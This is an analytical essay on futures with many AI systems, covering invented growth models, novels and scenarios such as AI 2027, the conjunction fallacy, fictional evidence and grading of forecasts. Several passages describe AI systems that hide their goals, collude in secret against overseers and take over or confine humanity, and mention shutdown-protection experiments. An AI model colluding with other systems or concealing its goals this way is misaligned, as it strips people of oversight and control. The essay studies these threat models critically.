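A stable balance could arise if hospitals and courts paid extra for trustworthy AI while it was rare. Let x be the share of cooperative systems, and suppose the reward for cooperating is 0.03 × (1 − x) and the cost is 0.01. The two are equal when two-thirds of the systems are cooperative. The cooperative share shrinks when it is above two-thirds, because the reward is then less than the cost, and grows when it is below.

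The reward might instead grow as cooperative systems spread, perhaps because they refuse to trade with systems that mistreat people. If the reward is 0.03 × x, the share of cooperative systems grows only when it is above one third. With the same systems and rules, they would take over if they started at 90 percent of the population and die out if they started at 20 percent. Early decisions about which systems to release, and how widely, could therefore matter for a very long time.

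The effect of newcomers depends on the same difference. If concern always reduces growth by 0.10 per period, one indifferent newcomer among a million cooperative systems of the same size will match their combined size after about 140 periods. If cooperative systems gain from being common, the newcomer will shrink instead.

A treaty can ban new AI systems, as the Zoneminds' does in *Reign of Steel*, but the existing systems may still grow at different rates. To preserve the mix, the treaty would also have to limit how much each system could expand or take from the others, and the parties would have to be able to enforce those limits. It would have to take effect early, too, because if only 1 percent of the systems were still cooperative by then, it would preserve only that 1 percent.

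A lasting balance also does not necessarily include people. In the fastest version of Critch's story, three automated organisations agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. The agreement prevents a war between them, but each fills its own sector with factories until people can no longer survive.

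## What a story or scenario can show

The growth rates and prices in the models above are invented, and so are the AI systems in the novels and scenarios. A reader can still use a good story to show that an outcome is conceivable, expose an assumption in an argument, or test a plan. Estimating how likely an outcome is requires evidence from outside the story.

### Conceivable outcomes and hidden assumptions

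One coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. In the authorised *Foundation* sequels, the robot Daneel cares about humanity and secretly steers it for about twenty thousand years. The story shows that an AI system could care about people without obeying them or leaving them in charge of their own affairs.

The story has to be internally consistent. The labour camps in *Reign of Steel* are a weak example of how people might survive, because the Zoneminds' automated factories could probably replace the labourers. A story may also rely on physics that doesn't exist, such as the faster-than-light travel in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, so a conceivable outcome can still be impossible.

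Comparing two stories can reveal an assumption that neither states. "Loss of control", one of the endings by the Centre for Future Generations, contains nearly the same bargain as the race ending of AI 2027. In 2032, most of the world's advanced AI systems turn out to have hidden goals, many of which conflict. The systems negotiate in secret for months, because each fears that open conflict would destroy them all, and then build a joint successor called Descendent to pursue a weighted compromise between their goals. The joint successor in AI 2027 kills nearly everyone, but Descendent spares a network of safe zones with a combined area the size of North America, because a few of the systems that built it had kept a lot of empathy for people.

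Anyone who argues that a merger of AI systems would mean human extinction therefore assumes that no system in the merger cares about people, or that those that care have too little bargaining power. The two stories differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't prove that the outcome depends on this assumption. The earlier bargaining formula gives a better reason to think so, since one system that will give up enough for people's survival can outweigh any number that will give up nothing. However, the formula covers only survival. People in the safe zones are healthy and comfortable, but they aren't allowed to leave, birth rates collapse, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain.

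### Testing a plan against several futures

The Centre chose scenarios that were varied as well as plausible, so that policymakers could look for policies that work in many different futures. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project similarly called for concrete stress tests of AI policy proposals. One plan that could be tested this way is to have several independent companies build powerful AI systems, in the hope that the systems will restrain one another.

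| Future | Does the plan protect people? |
|---|---|
| One system pulls far ahead of the rest | No, because the others are too weak to stop it |
| Several systems stay equally strong, and some care about people | Possibly, if people survive any fighting |
| Several indifferent systems can make binding deals | No, because they can divide everything among themselves |
| Progress levels off and AI systems remain tools | People don't need this protection |

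The table doesn't estimate how likely each future is, but it shows that the plan needs a way to prevent deals among the AI systems, such as Drexler's limits on memory and communication. The plan fails in two of the four rows, but its chance of failing could be higher or lower than 50 percent because the four futures need not be equally likely. Success in every row would not prove the plan safe either. Few analysts include a hostile AI in their scenarios, so a plan could succeed in all of them and still fail against a hostile AI.

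Plans can also depend on timing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi advises people to prepare for very rapid progress in 2027, possibly including superintelligence. He considers a plan bad if it would take too long in that case, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

Scenario planners often defend their method by citing the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described futures in which oil became scarce and much more expensive. After the oil shock of 1973, Wack argued that scenarios are valuable when they change how managers understand their business, even if they don't predict events. Shell's experience is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because companies that prepared for shocks that never came have less reason to publicise their planning.

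### Why a detailed story seems likely

A story becomes less probable with every detail its author adds, but it can feel more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, start from the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two things cannot both happen more often than either one does. People break this rule because they often judge probability by how typical a description seems, and a longer description can seem more typical than a shorter one.

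Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment with two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Each group saw only one of the statements, so the first group had no reason to read its statement as "a suspension without an invasion".

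Suppose a scenario has eight steps, from the automation of AI research to a treaty between two AI systems, and each step has a probability of 0.8 if all the earlier ones have happened. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 800 contain the first step, 640 the first two and 512 the first three. About 168 contain all eight, so the probability of the whole story is about 0.17. The story will probably not happen, which may surprise a reader who finds each step convincing.

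The result also changes a great deal with small changes to the steps:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all eight |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 |

Most people would describe a step with a probability of 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.9 in much the same words, perhaps as "likely". A story told in words therefore cannot show whether eight such steps have a combined probability of 6 percent or 43 percent.

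The ending of an unlikely story may still be likely, because other routes may lead there. If five other stories end the same way, each has a probability of 0.1, and no two of the stories can both happen, then the ending has a probability of 0.67 with the original story included. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one story and ignores the alternatives will underestimate the danger.

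A story can also give someone a good reason to raise an estimate. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a cause for a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. Someone who has never considered a secret pact between AI systems should probably take the possibility more seriously after reading AI 2027. How much more seriously depends on how likely the steps in the story are, which the reader needs other evidence to judge.

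### Fictional evidence

*Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines the fallacy in its title as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction. Yudkowsky named the fallacy in a 2003 talk and explained it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had found that when advanced AI came up, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

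Yudkowsky's main objection is that stories have no probability distributions. A forecaster can give each of three possible outcomes a probability, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a man entering an alien spacecraft carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent probability and a black discus with 45 percent. Characters may be ignorant, but the author cannot fill gaps in the story with "I don't know".

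Another objection is that a famous story draws attention to one possibility before anyone has a reason to single it out. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with two equally likely versions, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Picking out one as worth discussing takes a good deal of evidence, but a film presents one without that evidence. *The Matrix* also leads people to ask who would win a war between humans and machines, although a superintelligence might leave no time for one.

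Yudkowsky says viewers treat films less like prophecies and more like historical cases, as though the events had happened on another planet. He describes making the same mistake himself. In a discussion about whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character from a Vinge novel who had them and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of someone who didn't exist.

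Stories about AI factions partly avoid one of his complaints, that films make people forget how many kinds of AI mind are possible. *Reign of Steel*, for example, has eighteen AIs with different philosophies. But such stories still encourage readers to ask which side will win, and readers may come to think that the eighteen philosophies are all the possibilities.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends fiction as a kind of thought experiment. A novelist, like a scientist in a laboratory, can set up an artificial situation that makes something easier to notice than it is in ordinary life. This describes Conitzer's use of the ants well. Elgin's view is also compatible with most of Yudkowsky's argument, because a reader can notice a possibility in a novel and then look elsewhere for evidence of how likely it is.

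Yudkowsky also thinks the worst effect of other people's stories is that readers stop using their own imaginations, and Elgin's defence doesn't remove this worry. Reading several stories with conflicting assumptions may help, since it is harder to mistake any one of them for the only possibility. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that stories may also influence future AI systems through their training data. But even if a story influences an event, it isn't evidence that the event was likely.

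### Which plots writers choose

Some kinds of future make better stories than others. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. Bostrom thought such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, though the scenario might be much more probable than one in which human heroes defeat an army of robots.

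A story about a contest between AI factions usually needs opponents of similar strength, because otherwise the contest ends too soon. Suppose that several AI systems are evenly matched in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, while in the other 900 one system wins at once or nothing dramatic happens. If writers turn half of the balanced futures into stories but only 1 percent of the others, they will write 50 stories about balanced factions and 9 about everything else. Balanced factions would then appear in about 85 percent of the stories but only 10 percent of the futures. We therefore can't estimate how likely a balance of power is by counting novels, though this selection effect doesn't make one unlikely.

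Writers also need motives that readers can follow. A writer can explain Overmind's hatred or Beijing's wish to leave the solar system in a sentence. It would be difficult to write dialogue for an AI that cared only about a mathematical pattern no person could understand. Fiction therefore probably has too many AI systems that hate, love or fear people, relative to those whose goals have nothing to do with people.

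Human characters have to matter too. In *The Fall of Hyperion* Meina Gladstone orders the destruction of the farcasters, and in *Person of Interest* Harold Finch releases a virus. If AI systems settled everything among themselves in a few seconds, neither character would have anything to do. Games need human characters even more, because some people must survive for the players to have roles.

Analysts have similar reasons to choose some futures over others. Officials can learn something from a scenario like AI 2027, in which a committee's vote decides the ending, but they can do little with one in which no human decision matters. Scenarios written for governments are therefore likely to exaggerate how much governments can still change.

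### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains dates and numbers, so parts of it can be compared with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of its team, made this comparison for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated a pace for each measure, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The table gives some of the predictions they checked.

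| Prediction | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading developer's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading developer worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading American developer's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year in the story takes about eighteen months in reality. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that, with more data, the figure was "more like 75%".

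These percentages depend on several judgements. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent from the start, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category. The scenario's team also scored reality very low on how much AI speeds up AI software research. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story.

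In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. In "China Wakes Up", a part of AI 2027 set in mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The update concluded that this had apparently not happened.

The update also uses the scenario to make a new forecast. Kokotajlo describes the method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it, and adjusting its speed. At 75 percent of the original pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. A scenario can contribute to a forecast in this way, but the forecast depends mostly on the measurements.

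By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4 percent. They warn that their new calculations may contain errors. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Zvi thinks the chance of this is somewhat below 50 percent.

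All these grades measure how fast AI is advancing. They provide almost no evidence about the goals of the systems in AI 2027 or whether those systems would make a pact. The two endings share every event until October 2027, so even a perfect match between the story and reality up to that point would not favor either ending. Evidence about AI systems' attitudes would have to come from other sources, such as experiments on whether models deceive their developers or protect one another from shutdown.

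A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that people can check benchmark scores and revenue, but cannot grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The reader hopes that research on models' internal workings will eventually make alignment measurable too.

The grading provides some evidence about relative power, one of the five inputs. The leading American developers turned out to be closer together than in AI 2027, which makes several AI systems of similar strength a little more plausible. The gap could still widen if one company automated its research first.

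### Changing one input at a time

A forecast can be right about most of its inputs and still fail because one is wrong. Another comment on the grading quotes a retrospective on earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. They came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But they expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200 percent. Over five years, a 30 percent annual improvement multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while a 200 percent improvement multiplies it by 243.

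With a story about several AI systems, a reader can look for inputs of this kind in three steps:

1. Write down what the story assumes about each of the five inputs.
2. Change one input and keep the others as they are.
3. Work out whether people still survive, and whether their welfare and their say in their own affairs change. Then restore the input and change another.

As an example, suppose that machines in *Reign of Steel* can do all human labour using fewer resources.

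| Input | Original setting | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | From hostile (Overmind) to protective (Washington) | Same |
| Relative power | No Zonemind can dictate to the rest, and people are much weaker | Same |
| Usefulness of people | Some Zoneminds need labourers, others need test subjects or brain tissue | Nobody needs labourers |
| Enforcement | The borders mostly hold, despite covert war | Same |
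| Entry | The treaty bans new AI systems, though Tokyo broke the ban | Same |

Beijing, Paris and Tel Aviv would lose their main reason for feeding their slaves. Most of the slaves would probably die, whether the Zoneminds killed them or just stopped looking after them. Brisbane and Denver would still have their other uses for people, so their captives would be no better off. The six exterminating Zoneminds would keep killing people.

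Little changes for people in the British Isles or the Washington Protectorate, because neither London nor Washington depends on their labour. Humanity would therefore survive, though in smaller numbers.

If only Washington were made hostile, an organised human nation would remain in Britain, and if only London were, one would remain in the Protectorate. Both nations would disappear only if both Zoneminds were hostile, so a reader who changed one Zonemind at a time could underestimate how much depends on the two.
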